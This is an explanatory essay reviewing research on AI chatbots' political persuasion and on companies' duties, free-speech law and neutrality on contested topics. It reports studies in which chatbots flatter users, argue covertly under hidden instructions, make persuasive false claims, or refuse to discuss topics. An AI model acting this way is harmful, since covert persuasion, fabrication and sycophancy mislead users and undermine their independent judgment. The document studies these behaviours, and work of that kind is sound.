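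*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports on conversations in which an AI had instructions either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues including housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days when the AI argued against them, but didn't raise it when the AI argued for them. One possible reason is that people were already fairly confident, which left little room for an increase. Chatbots that agreed with people about personal disputes made them more certain, but this result makes it harder to assume that the same would happen with immigration.

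Flattery's larger effect could be on whom people talk to. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, people using a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. When given a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, though they didn't think its advice was better.

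This is the best experimental evidence that talking to AI can reduce the appeal of talking to people. It also suggests how chatbots could become a default venue for contested discussion even if no school or employer stops hosting it. But the conversations were about personal matters, and people may not look for the same comfort when they ask about gun control.

### AI against trained persuaders

Talking to other people also changes minds, so a fair test of AI's effect needs human persuaders for comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with highly skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation with a person or an AI model that argued for it. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers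 didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, and how many points further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
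| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight hours on research and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have said in their place. (The last row comes from a separate comparison within that follow-up study.)

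The AI models beat the debaters mainly by saying more. They replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and only tied with the coached debaters.

The number of claims a chatbot made strongly predicted how much it persuaded people, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. Participants were poor at noticing when a partner had made things up. A chatbot's success in changing someone's mind is therefore little evidence that its side has the better case. In a classroom, other students can challenge a doubtful claim before the next one is made, but a person alone with a chatbot has to catch it without help.

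Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI had a similar advantage over human canvassers in persuading people to donate real money. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

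Most of the change in opinion didn't last. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

These were also strangers typing to one another, and the researchers acknowledge that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. Mutz's work on cross-cutting exposure is mostly about such people, and a debater whom nobody can see, even a world champion, is a poor substitute for a colleague.

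In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading AI models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a political subject with a chatbot that tries to change their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The team built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

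After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

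The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month changed by about 1 percentage point after the covert argument and about 21 points after the open conversation. The 1-point change has a margin of error of nearly three points, so on that question alone the covert effect could be zero.

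The covert chatbot had few chances. It brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But rarity explains only part of the weak result. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who heard one was about:

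0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A covert conversation typically contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in an open one, and a passing remark is easy to ignore.

The tenfold gap between the open and covert effects also partly reflects when the researchers measured each one. People gave their opinions straight after the open conversation, but they may have seen a covert argument weeks earlier. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 14% of AI's effect remained after several months. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded as much, it would shrink from 0.36 to about 0.05. The covert effect would presumably fade too.

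Covert argument also had a drawback for the chatbot's owner. Participants in the covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased than other participants did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it after the study.

### What this means for ordinary use

Most people seem to give chatbots few chances to change their views on a contested topic. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. At those rates, someone who had the minimum of ten conversations a week required for payment would discuss immigration about once every eight months and abortion about once every five years. The share is higher for broader categories. The researchers cite a September 2026 Anthropic analysis in which 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

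These averages are reassuring about people who mainly want help with recipes and spreadsheets, but less so about people who discuss contested topics with a chatbot by default. The second group raises these topics on purpose and may discuss them at length, so their conversations look more like the open conversation in the experiment than the covert ones. If the displacement claim were true, the results for covert argument would apply least to the people it describes.

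Still, ChatGPT and Claude normally have no instructions to change a user's mind, so 21 points is probably too high for an ordinary conversation, even about politics. But a chatbot can influence people without such instructions. In a study described in Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026), people's social and political opinions shifted after they read summaries that popular chatbots wrote in answer to simple history questions. According to Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026), the shifts were subtle and happened even when the summaries were accurate.

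Choosing which values to emphasise can have a similar effect. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 336 people to decide whether to change American defence spending after talking to either a neutral chatbot or one that framed the question around particular values. The framing changed the budgets they chose. University of Washington researchers gave 299 Republicans and Democrats deliberately biased versions of ChatGPT and found that the bias could also sway their views, according to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*. One of their tests included covenant marriage, an issue on which few people have firm views.

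A slant in ordinary answers is therefore worth measuring even if no company intends to persuade anyone. People in a classroom also have biases, but they are unlikely to all share the same one.

### Political knowledge and false beliefs

Chatbots are good at informing people, but search engines are often just as good. In their first trial, Luettgau and colleagues had 1,147 people research political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount, and the chatbot users took 6% to 10% less time. *AI chatbots and political learning*, by Taylor and Richey, reports a similar result from two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those with no outside help and about as much as those who used Google.

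Chatbots do better when the alternative is a long official document. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 Californians either the state's voter guide or a chatbot that drew its answers from the guide, before the November 2024 election. The guide was 144 pages long, with four or five pages on each ballot proposal. Chatbot users did 18% better on questions that required reading further into the guide, but no better on basic ones. They were also about half as likely to be very confident in a wrong answer, nearly the opposite of flattery's effect in the personal disputes.

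The chatbot also seemed to make people more curious. People who used it spent 80% longer looking into an issue they had said was important to their vote, and were 73% more likely to explore other proposals. But a week later, both groups did equally well on a similar quiz taken without the guide or the chatbot. The chatbot had no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted.

Between the two quizzes, people in the same study could keep using their source, the chatbot or the guide. Those who used the chatbot most scored higher on the second quiz, while those who used the guide most wrote better explanations of how they planned to vote. This comparison wasn't randomized, because people chose how much to use their source. Working through a long text may give people more practice at putting an argument together, though more thoughtful people may also read more of a guide.

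Correcting false beliefs is the best-established benefit of the persuasive power that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Other researchers have repeated the approach, and in a 2026 review cited by Velez and colleagues, the average reduction across nine trials was 0.45 standard deviations. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite newer work by Costello's group in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. So whether a conversation with a chatbot makes someone's beliefs more accurate depends on what its operators tell it to argue.

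### An AI opponent or a human one

Chatbots can also present the opposing views that students don't hear in classrooms where contested issues are no longer discussed. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 people talk to chatbots that argued against their most extreme political opinions, and those opinions became more moderate.

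A chatbot may be no better than a person or a fixed text at moderating people's views. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* describes an experiment on immigration that compared an AI chatbot, human persuaders and a fixed text. All three moved people about 10 percentage points closer to moderate positions, with no statistically significant difference between them. This is compatible with AI's clear win over the debaters if AI's advantage comes from how much information it provides and all three groups received about the same amount. The AI's goal of moving people toward the middle of the scale is also a political choice, because people with extreme views may have good reasons for them.

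Moderating people's opinions doesn't necessarily make them dislike the other side less. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), arguing about a political issue with an AI partner didn't, overall, reduce participants' preference for their own party's supporters more than a similar task without AI did. There was weak evidence of a benefit when participants argued for their own side (p = 0.058), but none when they had to argue for the other side.

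The identity a chatbot takes on may also matter. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a chatbot posed as a supporter of one party and then agreed or disagreed with the participant. Polarisation fell when the chatbot defied expectations, either by claiming to support the participant's party and disagreeing, or by claiming to support the other party and agreeing. Such surprises happen by chance in classrooms and workplaces, since people seldom follow their party on everything.

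People are much less reluctant to engage with an AI political opponent than a human one. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), partisans would spend almost twice as long thinking about their own death to avoid talking to a human opponent as to avoid talking to an AI one. In experiments by Louise Lu and Zakary Tormala, described in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to an opposing message when they thought AI had written it, and felt less hostile to the other side afterwards. This fits Mutz and Martin's finding that people tolerate more disagreement from an impersonal source.

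Because talking to a chatbot is easy, it could replace conversations with human opponents or prepare people for them. In the *Synthetic Contact* experiments, people who had discussed immigration with a chatbot representing the other party were six percentage points more likely than others to choose a conversation with a real member of that party. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the flattering AI made people less satisfied with their interactions with real people. A chatbot that disagrees with people may therefore lead them back to human discussion, while one that agrees may draw them away from it. The comparison is loose, since the first study was about politics and the second about personal life, but it matters because most people in the second study preferred the flattering AI.

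AI can also help two people talk to each other. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in an online political argument an assistant that suggested phrasings they could accept, edit or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express and argue for their views. Neither changed their position on the policy. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to what a good discussion teacher does. It kept both humans in the conversation, whereas a chatbot replaced one of them in the later trials by Hruschka and Appel and in *Synthetic Contact*.

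### Teenagers, long use and arguing face to face

None of the main experiments can show how these effects work in teenagers. Hackenburg and colleagues accepted only adults, Velez and colleagues recruited registered voters, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were mostly well past school age. Teenagers could be easier to persuade because fewer of their political views are settled, or harder to fool because they have used chatbots for longer. One teacher of eight- and nine-year-olds in Queens, New York, told Sparks that pupils who used chatbots had become less willing to solve problems with one another. The teacher had no comparison group, but the observation is a reason to run an experiment with children.

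The experiments were also short. The longest lasted eight weeks after the first month of ordinary use, while a student who starts using a chatbot at 13 will have used one for five years by the end of high school. Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the covert effect grew from week to week. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated persuasive conversations sustain or add to the effect of a single one. The three-week change in whom people turned to for advice could level off or continue, and nobody has followed users long enough to find out.

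The largest gap in the experiments is the skill of disagreeing in person. They measured opinions, quiz scores, donations and letters, but not whether people could listen to someone who was upset with them, answer that person's point and stay on speaking terms. Pranav Khadpe, a researcher on the flattery study, told Sparks that "sometimes social friction is essential" to social development.

Researchers could test this in schools that still allow contested discussion by randomly assigning some civics classes to practise arguing about immigration with a chatbot and others with classmates, for the same number of hours over a school year. Each student would then argue about immigration face to face with a student from another school who disagreed. Judges who didn't know how either student had practised would score how accurately each restated the other's view and how well they responded to it.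 The students could also say whether they would be willing to talk to each other again.

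## Whether becoming a main place for discussion creates duties

Any company has some duties to its customers, such as not misleading them about its product. A chatbot maker might acquire further duties on contested topics because some users have nowhere else to ask, its choices reach millions of people, it has few competitors, or many of its users are minors. These could be moral duties even where no government could lawfully enforce them.

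A 15-year-old in Texas might want to know whether teachers should use a student's new name and pronouns when the parents object. The state's Senate Bill 12 prohibits school employees and third parties from providing "instruction, guidance, activities, or programming" on sexual orientation or gender identity, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2026). The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that the limits cover every grade. In February 2026 the court temporarily stopped the Houston, Katy and Plano districts from enforcing parts of the law, but KPRC Click2Houston's *A judge hits pause on parts of SB 12* (2026) notes that all other districts still had to follow it. The three districts had failed to defend their position, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Students Get Relief From Ban on Gender Identity Groups* (2026), so the order is weak evidence about whether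 the law is constitutional. The student in this example attends school in another district and asks a chatbot at home, on her own phone.

### Having nowhere else to ask

The argument from reliance has four premises:

1. People have an important interest in understanding the political and moral questions that they and their fellow citizens decide.
2. Some people have only a chatbot to ask.
3. The company knows this and offers its product for such questions.
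4. Anyone who knowingly meets an important need for people with no alternative owes them more care than a seller whose customers can go elsewhere.

The conclusion is that the company owes these users dependable answers and should not drop a topic without good reason. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, supports the first premise with an argument from the philosopher Marciel. Marciel argues that citizens need information to advance their own views competently, and that they need their fellow citizens to be informed enough not to push for harmful or unjust policies. On this view, other Texans also have a stake in the answer the student gets, since she will be able to vote in three years.

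The second premise has to be true of some people, but why it is true of them doesn't matter. A teenager in a town where nobody ever discussed gender identity relies on a chatbot as much as one whose teacher stopped discussing it last year. Displacement would increase the number of such people, but the argument doesn't depend on it. The surveys suggest that they are a minority, since most children would rather ask a trusted adult. If the Texas student has an aunt she can talk to, the argument is much weaker in her case. But the company can't tell which users have someone to talk to, so in practice it would have to take the same care with all of them.

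People can acquire duties from a position they did nothing to create. If a council closes a bridge and a ferry becomes the only way across, the ferry's owner owes passengers a safe crossing, though not a new bridge. The company may likewise have duties, even though Texas closed the classroom to this discussion and it seems unfair for a business to inherit a school's obligations. Matthew Kramer, whom Brown quotes, argues similarly that social media companies have no moral obligation to keep their platforms running, but must respect free expression while they control a public forum.

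Kramer's argument applies less well to chatbots, because their users have no audience to lose, unlike someone whose post is removed from a platform. Brown points out that people are still free to ask a chatbot anything, even if its makers have programmed it not to answer. Any duty to the student therefore has to rest on her interest in getting information rather than on a right to speak.

### One set of choices, millions of answers

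The argument from scale holds however much discussion has moved to AI. The framing of an answer can shift people's opinions, as the experiments with history summaries and defence budgets found. A company influences that framing for all its users at once through training and standing instructions. People should take more care over a choice when it affects more people, especially if the choice is easy to check. So a company with a popular chatbot should look for slant in the chatbot's answers and correct any it finds.

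Scale matters partly because individual teachers' biases tend to cancel out. Suppose 10,000 teachers lean one way or the other on an issue, typically by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and their leans are independent and average zero in the long run. Across all their classes, the average lean would typically be about:

10 / √10,000 = 0.1 points

A chatbot that leaned by 10 points would expose all its users to a lean 100 times as large as the average lean across teachers whose biases were independent and mostly cancelled out. Real teachers share textbooks, training and state laws, so their biases would cancel less completely.

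Newspapers also reach many people, and few would say that a large readership obliges a paper to be neutral. In 1974 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* that Florida could not force a newspaper to print replies from candidates it had criticised. That decision limits what a state may require, but it doesn't settle what a fair editor should do. Anyone can read a newspaper's editorial and answer it in public, but a student who asks a chatbot sees only the answer it wrote for her. She can't tell whether that answer favours one side, or whether a classmate who asked the same thing got a different one. The company can find out by testing thousands of answers, which is a good reason for it to do so and publish the results.

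### When a few companies answer most questions

When outlets compete, no single one usually has a duty to cover every view. A conservative magazine can leave the liberal case to a liberal one because readers can buy either. The argument from concentration is that people lose this choice if a few companies answer most of their questions and the companies' chatbots make much the same arguments. Citizens still need a range of views, so each company would have to supply more of that range itself, or the government would have to make room for more companies.

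This argument depends on chatbots being a main place for discussion, whether or not they became one by displacing discussion elsewhere. People who still argue about immigration at work lose little if ChatGPT and Gemini give similar answers. There is only partial evidence that the two chatbots' answers are similar.

Brown discusses a comparable problem on social media, where by one estimate the top 1% of authors on Twitter, now X, received 80% of views. Brown suggests antitrust measures, or public grants for forums with different recommendation algorithms, but opposes letting the state choose a platform's algorithm because officials could abuse that power. The equivalent for chatbots would be to help new ones enter the market without dictating their answers.

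Duties could also make concentration worse. A large company can afford to test its model on hundreds of political topics and hire people to review the results, while a small competitor may not be able to. The more serious worry is that duties to host debate would entrench AI as the venue, when the better remedy is to reopen debate in schools, workplaces and media. The Texas Tribune reports that Texas has defended its ban on certain student clubs partly by arguing that students may still meet off campus. A state could similarly defend a ban on classroom discussion by pointing out that students can ask a chatbot at home, and better chatbot answers would make that defence more convincing.

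Still, a bad answer would certainly leave the student worse off, and there is no reason to think legislators would notice it and feel pressured. The worry about entrenchment is strongest as an objection to ambitious duties, such as building debate features to attract people who would otherwise talk to each other, and it is a weak objection to a duty to answer accurately and fairly when someone has already asked.

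### Teenagers, legislatures and parents

Companies have a reason to take extra care with minors even if displacement never happens. People who deal with minors owe them more care than they owe adults, because minors are less able to judge what they hear and to protect themselves. Chatbot companies know that teenagers use their products and that some ask about contested topics, so they should take particular care not to flatter these users or encourage dependence. This would apply to the Texas student even if she had ten adults to ask. How much extra care she needs is harder to say, because the main experiments on persuasion and flattery left teenagers out.

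If a technology company gives a 15-year-old access to a subject that legislators or parents deliberately removed, it may be overriding a legitimate decision. Voters elected the legislators who passed S.B. 12 and can replace them, and parents are responsible for bringing up their children. The company isn't accountable to voters or parents in the same way. The case for letting parents decide is also stronger when a 15-year-old is less able to judge for herself.

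The legislature's authority is narrower than this suggests. Texas has argued in court that the First Amendment does not protect speech by school districts or their employees, according to The Texas Tribune. That argument applies to what a school tells a student, not to what she reads at home. It could extend to a chatbot that her school provides, since S.B. 12 also covers third parties. A company that sells a tutoring product to Texas schools should follow the law in that product, even if its ordinary chatbot answers the same question.

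Parents still have authority over a child at home, but a company seldom knows what a particular parent wants. In the Pew survey, far more parents objected to their child using a chatbot for emotional support than to using one for news. On that basis, a company could reasonably answer children's questions about public policy unless a parent has blocked the topic, and be more careful with personal questions.

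American courts disagree about how far government may restrict minors to support parents. Bloomberg Government's *Florida’s Teen Social Media Ban Gets Blocked Temporarily* reports that a federal court, in a preliminary ruling on Florida's social media law, wrote that young people have a right to learn "even without the authorization of their parents". But in June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors on social media. Masnick and Gellis criticise that decision in *netchoice*, a collection of posts on Techdirt.

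### The right to receive information

Free-speech rights may limit governments' control over what chatbots say about contested topics, and Brown considers whose rights those might be. The chatbot probably has no interests for such a right to protect, so the users and the company are likelier holders.

The case for users is that freedom of speech includes the freedom to hear. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, consider this the strongest ground for protecting chatbot output. They note that the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by post without deciding whether the foreign government had any rights of its own. In an example close to the student's case, they argue that a state law restricting AI output about abortion or gender identity would keep people from hearing arguments that bear on their political and moral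 decisions.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) agrees that restrictions on AI can raise serious constitutional issues when they affect human readers and listeners. In an earlier version, which Brown discusses, Sunstein relied on a 1972 case about Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist who had been invited to speak at an American university. The Supreme Court recognised that refusing Mandel a visa affected the rights of Americans who wanted to hear him, but it let the refusal stand, which shows that a right to hear can give way to another interest.

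Others doubt that chatbot output is speech. Salib (2024), a legal scholar, argues that the First Amendment does not protect it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that a corporation, unlike a language model, is made up of people who have speech rights of their own.

Even if users have this right, what governments should do about it depends on how the right is interpreted. Marciel describes two interpretations of a citizen's right to information. Under the first, the government should mostly leave information providers alone and let them compete. Under the second, it should make sure citizens are well informed, for example by funding public media or requiring private media to present different views fairly. Brown notes that the second interpretation could justify forcing chatbots to answer questions about controversial topics, or to give contrasting answers to the same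 question.

Neither reading gives the student a direct claim against the company, because the First Amendment applies only to governments. If Texas banned chatbots from discussing gender identity, she could argue that the state had violated her right to receive information. She would have no such claim if the company chose on its own to avoid the subject.

The company would probably challenge a law ordering it to answer her, citing its own free speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that social media platforms make protected "expressive choices" when they decide which posts to show. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) argues that the same protection covers an AI company's choices about training data, goals and guardrails. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) traces a shift in the Court's decisions since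 the 1970s, from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting editors' control over what they publish. Mei expects courts to strike down most rules on how platforms moderate content, and regrets this because it leaves lawmakers largely unable to limit concentrated power over communication.

The company's claim is weaker than a newspaper's in one respect, because an editor usually reads an article before printing it, while nobody at the company has read the answer the student gets. Volokh and colleagues admit that it may be hard to decide whether a company's rights cover output that no human there could have predicted. Brown adds that users may not see a guardrail as conveying a message, which matters because conduct usually counts as expression in American law only if an audience would recognise a message in it. Courts are still working out how broadly *Moody* applies. Techdirt's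 *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises a California ruling that protected platforms' decisions to block speech but not their decisions to recommend it.

### What American courts have decided about chatbots

The best-known ruling came in May 2025, in a lawsuit that blamed Character.AI for the death of a 14-year-old user. The company argued that its users had a right to receive what its chatbots said. The judge let it rely on its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the chatbots' output was speech, partly because the company hadn't explained why words strung together by a language model should count. *The Listener’s First Amendment* notes the odd result that the company could assert "a right to receive speech the court would not yet call speech".

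The case settled without a definitive answer, according to *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026). The law firm Davis+Gilbert contrasts the case with a ruling in which a Georgia state court suggested that chatbot output could be expressive speech.

The free-speech organisation FIRE warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that if AI output had no protection, government would have "almost limitless power" over the information chatbots give people. Protection would still allow some regulation. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that rules on chatbots are acceptable if lawmakers tailor them to a particular harm.

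Teenagers may find it hard to go to court themselves to defend a right to receive information. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, a federal appeals court considered a Texas law that required social media companies to filter harmful material for minors (Douglas, 2026). The court held that a 16-year-old who used social media to research topics for his debate team, and the others who sued with him, lacked standing to challenge the filtering rule because it regulated the platforms and not them. Trade associations for the platforms succeeded on the separate ground that Section 230, a federal law on liability for content that other people post, overrode the rule. The court did not reach the First Amendment questions. Section 230 may be less useful to a chatbot company, because its product writes its own answers.

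### What each party owes the student

When the student asks her question at home, the company should answer accurately and fairly. It should also tell her that it keeps a record of the conversation, since she may be trusting it with something private. If she asks on a school product that has to avoid the subject, the company should say plainly that the topic is unavailable there, because a vague reply could leave her thinking there is nothing more to know. The company has no duty to campaign against S.B. 12 or to offer its chatbot to teenagers forever. If it decides to exclude them, the argument from reliance supports giving notice and suggesting other places to ask.

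Texas owes teachers a clear law, because teachers who can't tell what a law prohibits tend to avoid more than they have to. If the state defends a classroom ban by saying that students have other options, it also takes on a duty to leave those options open. A law that barred chatbots from discussing gender identity would breach that duty, whatever courts decide about AI and the First Amendment.

Her school has to follow S.B. 12 while it is in force, but Texas law lets teachers discuss other controversial issues if they do so objectively. The student could practise weighing arguments about gun policy or immigration and use the same skills when she reads a chatbot's answer about pronouns. The school can also teach her to check what a chatbot tells her. If it dropped every difficult subject for fear of complaints, it couldn't fairly blame the legislature.

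The student's parents may set limits on her phone, and the company should respect any controls they use. S.B. 12 doesn't restrict what they say to her at home, so if they object to the chatbot, they can discuss the question with her themselves. That is too much to expect of some families. If she is asking because she is thinking about changing her own name, and has reason to fear her parents' reaction, the company could put her at risk by alerting them to the topic. Parental controls that limit when she uses a chatbot are safer in that respect than ones that reveal what she asked.

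Only other students can tell her what her classmates think. S.B. 12 also prohibits school clubs based on sexual orientation or gender identity, so students outside the three districts covered by the court order would have to organise any regular meetings on the subject themselves, away from school.

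## What neutrality, pluralism and exposure to other views would require

A company that owes the Texas student a fair answer still has to decide what that answer should contain. Its chatbot could set out every reasonable view, help her argue for the one she already holds, or point her to some reading and let her decide for herself. People have defended each of these approaches as fair, though they would give her quite different answers.

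### Aim, treatment and effect

Neutrality means not favouring one side of a contested topic, and a company can fail at it in three separate ways. Its aim is neutral if it doesn't intend to help either side. Its treatment is neutral if the chatbot gives equally good help to people on both sides. Its effect is neutral if the answers don't shift support from one side to the other.

Suppose 1,000 residents of a city ask a chatbot about an upcoming vote on capping rents, and 500 of them support the cap while 500 oppose it. The company has no view on rents, and its chatbot gives everyone the three best arguments for each side at equal length. Most residents have already heard from tenants' groups why a cap would help, but few have heard that caps may discourage builders. After reading the answer, 60 supporters switch sides and only 10 opponents do, so support falls from 500 to 450. The effect was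 not neutral, even though the company's aim and its treatment of the two sides were. To prevent the shift, the company would have had to treat the sides unequally by weakening or leaving out the argument that was new to most residents.

A rule with a neutral aim can still treat views unequally. A filter meant to keep sexual material from minors might block a teenager's question about same-sex marriage but allow one about religious objections to it.

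A company might also treat both sides equally for a partisan reason, such as pleasing the party in power. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* comes close to accusing Anthropic of this. It notes that the company's training rewards answers that may include lines about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions", and concludes that Anthropic is aligning Claude with current political demands. The line is weak evidence of motive, because a company that wanted to correct a left-wing lean might write it whether it cared about balance or about government contracts.

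Neutrality of treatment is much easier to test than neutrality of aim or effect, because outsiders can check it with paired prompts. Anthropic's standard mostly concerns treatment. Fortune reported that the company wants Claude to treat competing viewpoints "with equal depth" and engagement.

### The case that full neutrality is impossible

The philosopher John Rawls thought a state could not achieve every kind of neutrality at once. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper on inconsistent ideals in AI ethics, he considered neutrality of effect impossible, because institutions such as schools inevitably make some ways of life more popular than others, and he thought it futile to try to counteract these effects.

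Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, extend the argument to chatbots. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so it is already a position. The midpoint between left and right isn't neutral either, because moderate views are also political. Saying nothing favours whichever side is stronger. Even a company that achieved neutrality couldn't prove it, since nobody can fully know the company's intentions or predict all the consequences of its chatbot's answers. Language models also learn from text and ratings that biased people produce. Their answers vary too, so a model that is balanced on average can still give one student a slanted reply.

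These arguments are less damaging than they look, because they count against different things. The argument about silence concerns neutrality of effect, which Rawls had already given up on. The argument about tolerance shows that a chatbot can't be neutral towards every value, but a referee who believes in the rules of football can still be neutral between two teams. Fisher and colleagues similarly allow that neutral justification may be possible for people who grant that it rests on particular values. A chatbot can therefore be neutral between supporters and opponents of a rent cap, but not between people who want open discussion and people who want to end it.

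The team adopts the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality comes in degrees and proposes eight ways to approximate it. The table applies them to a question about the rent cap.

| Approach | What happens | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | It gives a related fact, such as the average rent | The choice of fact can favour a side |
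| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out all the reasonable views | Answers are long, and someone must decide what is reasonable |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as biased | A labelled answer can still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers everyone alike, whoever and wherever they are | It can't tailor answers to a person's needs |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own bias | The user hears fewer opposing views |
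| System transparency | The company publishes the model's overall lean | Users who know about a lean can still be swayed |
| Neutrality through diversity | Companies offer chatbots with different leans | Users must know the leans, and may get confused by contradictory answers |

Fisher and colleagues judged each approach on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and how much control it gives the user. None passes on all five. Uniform neutrality does best, failing only on user control. They rate refusal as fair, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that inaction favours the stronger side. If a chatbot won't discuss a rent cap, for example, the campaign with more money for posters benefits.

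Neutrality through diversity also has a practical problem. The team notes that most models leaned liberal when the paper was written, so the range of products this approach needs did not exist. Even if it did, a student who uses one chatbot would be exposed to only one lean. The team also proposes a "political nutrition label", which would break down a model's leanings on economic and social questions and list their possible sources. A school choosing a product might find this label useful, but few students would read it before asking for help with an essay.

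### Three kinds of pluralism

Pluralism means representing the range of reasonable views, or serving the people who hold them, when a single answer would leave some out. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) defines three versions of it. To see how much they differ, suppose 55% of a country's people think it is unfair for colleges to practise affirmative action, which here means giving some weight to race to help underrepresented groups. Another 30% think it is fair, and the remaining 15% would give weight to family income instead of race.

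*Overton pluralism* means giving the whole range of reasonable answers. (The Overton window is the range of views a society treats as acceptable.) Every user would hear all three positions, including the one that only 15% hold. The definition doesn't specify how much space each should get. In a 300-word answer, each position would get 100 words if space were divided equally, or 165, 90 and 45 words if it were divided in proportion to support.

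*Steerable pluralism* means that a model adapts faithfully to a particular perspective. A user who asks for the view that affirmative action is unfair would get a good statement of it. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, says researchers often use this approach to fit a model to a particular culture or group.

*Distributional pluralism* means matching a population's answers. If the chatbot gives each user one view, then across many conversations 55% of users would hear that the policy is unfair, 30% that it is fair, and 15% that colleges should consider income. If the chatbot assigned the answers at random, the share of users who heard a view other than their own would be:

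0.55 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 59%

That is a good deal of disagreement, but the majority would hear less of it. Only 45% of them would hear another view, compared with 85% of the smallest group. A student who asked three times would still have a 61% chance (0.85³) of never hearing about family income. Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating an opinion poll, and researchers test it with survey questions. It works badly for a student, who would get a view chosen at random without knowing it. Somebody also has to choose which population the answers should match, and an answer that matched Texas would differ from one that matched California.

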